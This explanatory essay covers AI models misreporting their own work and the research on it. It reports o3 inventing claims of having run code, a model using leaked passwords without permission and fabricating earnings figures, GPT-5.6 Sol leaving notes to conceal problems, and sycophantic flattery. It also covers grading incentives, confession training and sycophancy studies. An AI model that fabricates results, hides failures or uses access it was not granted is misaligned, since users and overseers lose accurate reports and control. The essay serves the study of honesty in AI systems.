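A model can misreport its own actions, which is harder to excuse as optimism than misjudging whether a repair works. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce described this behaviour in an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on its own laptop. When testers challenged such claims, it tended to defend them by making up more details.

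Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that OpenAI's system discarded the model's private reasoning between messages. When a user asked how the model had reached an earlier answer, it had no record of that reasoning and may have produced a plausible account instead. That could explain the later excuses, but not the first false claim.

In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models, several of which involved false or misleading accounts of work. All six came from unreleased models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. In one, a model could not find earnings figures for a California county. It searched public code for leaked passwords to data services, used one without permission, still found nothing and made the figures up. In another, a model had worked out an answer by running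 code, but its instructions required a citation, so it uploaded a file to the internet to cite (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

The case that looked most deliberate involved the summaries a model writes when a long task outgrows the amount of text it can handle at once. The model then continues working from the summary. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some summaries contained instructions to conceal problems. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives two examples. An agent building a financial model could not find the historical data its user wanted. In its summary, it suggested creating a sheet of plausible figures for 2024, disclosing this only if asked, and replying with only a link to the file. Another agent, compiling a list of suppliers without internet access, noticed that its sources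 might not match their labels and left an instruction not to mention this unless necessary. The model did not always follow such instructions when it resumed work, and OpenAI has since fixed this particular problem.

It is hard to tell from these cases how common false reports are. OpenAI said that Sol left concealing notes "many" times, but press accounts do not give the total number of summaries. The disclosures are also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what counts as an incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company has promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days, and that staff who disagree with a decision to withhold one can appeal to senior leaders.

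METR had already noted cheating and concealment when it evaluated Sol in June. METR (2026) found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch such behaviour would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. The argument is reasonable for overt behaviour such as a written instruction to hide an error, but weaker for concealment that leaves no written trace, because the incidents OpenAI shared would not include concealment that succeeded.

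### How grading can reward a false report

Training can produce false reports even when no one wants them. Suppose a grader reads only an agent's final report and gives one point for a completed task. An agent that fails the task scores zero if it admits the failure and one if it reports success, so training on these scores makes false reports more common.

Occasional inspection may not be enough to prevent this. Let c be the share of reports that the grader checks against the actual work, and k the number of points an agent loses when a check exposes a false report. If every check succeeds, a false report earns on average

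(1 − c) − c × k

An honest admission scores zero, so lying has a higher expected score whenever c is less than 1/(1 + k). If exposure only reduces the score to zero, k is zero and lying has the higher expected score unless the grader checks every report. With a penalty of four points, the grader can remove that advantage by checking slightly more than one report in five. The previous section's remedy for guessing works the same way, by scoring an error lower than an admission.

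A check has to examine the right evidence. A grader who confirms only that a report contains a citation will reward an agent for uploading a file and citing it. The press accounts do not establish that grading caused OpenAI's cases, but the case of the uploaded file fits this pattern. The invented earnings figures would be even harder to catch, because a grader might not have the true figures to compare them with. A grader could catch them by reading the log, which would show that the agent never found a source.

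### Training models to admit faults

Developers can also reward admissions separately. In work that OpenAI published in 2025, a model answered and then wrote a "confession" about how it had behaved. A separate reward for the confession depended only on its honesty. A model that had cheated could therefore keep any reward for the task and earn more by admitting that it had cheated. If one score had covered both, the model would have lost its task reward by confessing, much as a German prince's alchemist risked hanging by admitting that his process had failed.

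*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result as a low rate of false negatives, which means that the model seldom misbehaved without confessing. The rate of false confessions matters too, because a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives, but its confessions would be uninformative. If cheating earns points and confessing to it loses none, the confession reward gives the model no reason to stop cheating. It gives the developer better information, but someone still has to act on it. The grader must also be able to recognise an honest confession during training, or a model could earn the reward by denying misconduct that the grader had missed.

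A simpler method is to train on examples. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a set of 385 school-level questions, each with one true and one false answer. In each example, a model gives one of these answers, a user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. Only half of the 770 examples contain an error to admit, so a model cannot do well by always apologising. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them, although the examples covered only factual mistakes.

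That is an encouraging result from very little data, but it depends on somebody asking. A model could follow the instruction in the financial agent's note, to be open "only if asked", and still pass every test in which a user asks. OpenAI avoids this problem by requesting a confession after every answer. A company that uses agents can do the same by asking "What did you not do, and what did you make up?" at the end of every job.

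Both methods change the model that does the work, so honesty training might make it worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest behaviour in a small set of additional weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer switches these weights off while the model works and on to get a report. This protects the model's ordinary performance, but its statements to users during the work are no more honest than before.

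### Do models overclaim more to powerful users?

The yes-men at the Livermore laboratory may have shaded their reports to suit their superiors. AI models have a related tendency, called sycophancy, to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable". The company said its efforts to make better use of user feedback, among other changes, could have been partly responsible. A model trained on people's approval learns whatever pleases them, including confident wording. Roth's *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that the company released the update even though some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed "slightly off".

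This episode shows that a model can flatter users in general, but not whether it flatters a minister more than a clerk. The experiments that come closest to testing this have conflicting results.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had users state a wrong opinion and describe their level of expertise as beginner, intermediate or advanced. Models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and the claimed level of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

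*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that describing someone's skill is not the same as giving them a rank. Its experiments attributed answers to people with recognised positions, such as a board-certified physician on a medical question, and models deferred more to people of higher rank. It also argues that models may discount what users claim about themselves, because anybody can claim to be a professor. However, these physicians were third parties mentioned in the prompt, not the model's users.

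*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared the effect of a wrong answer from a "verified source" with that of the same answer from a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, the source's endorsement overturned between 45% and 88% of initially correct answers. The user had a smaller effect in most models. The two kinds of deference also seem to work differently inside the models. When the researchers removed a pattern of internal activity linked to sources from three models, agreement with a wrong source fell by 65 to 80 points. Removing the pattern linked to users had much less effect on that agreement. A model's deference to authoritative sources is therefore poor evidence of how it treats an important user.

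Details of the prompt can matter as much as rank. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that models deferred more to several authorities who agreed than to a single one. Moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end raised deference by up to 9.9 points. Researchers who don't control for such details could easily mistake their effects for effects of status.

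Another limit of these studies is that they test whether a model accepts somebody else's wrong answer, not whether it exaggerates its own work. Researchers could test exaggeration directly by giving an agent a task that it fails, then asking it to write a report for an intern, a manager or a chief executive. They would keep the work and the log the same and count how often the agent claimed success to each reader. Without such results, the claim that models overclaim more to powerful users is a guess. The theory of yes-men offers only modest support, because a subordinate's pay depends on the boss, whereas a model's training reward need not depend on the rank of the person it is addressing.

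### An illustration of compounding

People can exaggerate a model's report further as they pass it on. In an invented example, a start-up is testing an agent that processes invoices, and the agent handles 72% of them correctly. The agent's report gives 79%, because it counts some invoices it never checked. The team tells the chief executive 87%, leaving out a batch of badly scanned invoices it considers unrepresentative. The chief executive tells a funder 96%, which is what the team hopes to reach after the next upgrade.

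Each figure is only about a tenth higher than the one before, and each person could defend the change. But the funder cares about how many invoices people will still have to process. It expects 4% and will get 28%, which is seven times as many, so if it has planned for two clerks, it will need 14.

No one in this chain has to lie, and nobody after the agent needs to know that the first figure was wrong. The compounding can be avoided. A team that knew its agents usually overstated their results by a tenth could scale the 79% back to 72% before passing it on. The funder can also bypass the chain by having someone check 100 invoices chosen at random. The chief executive's figure implies about four errors, and the checker will find about 28.
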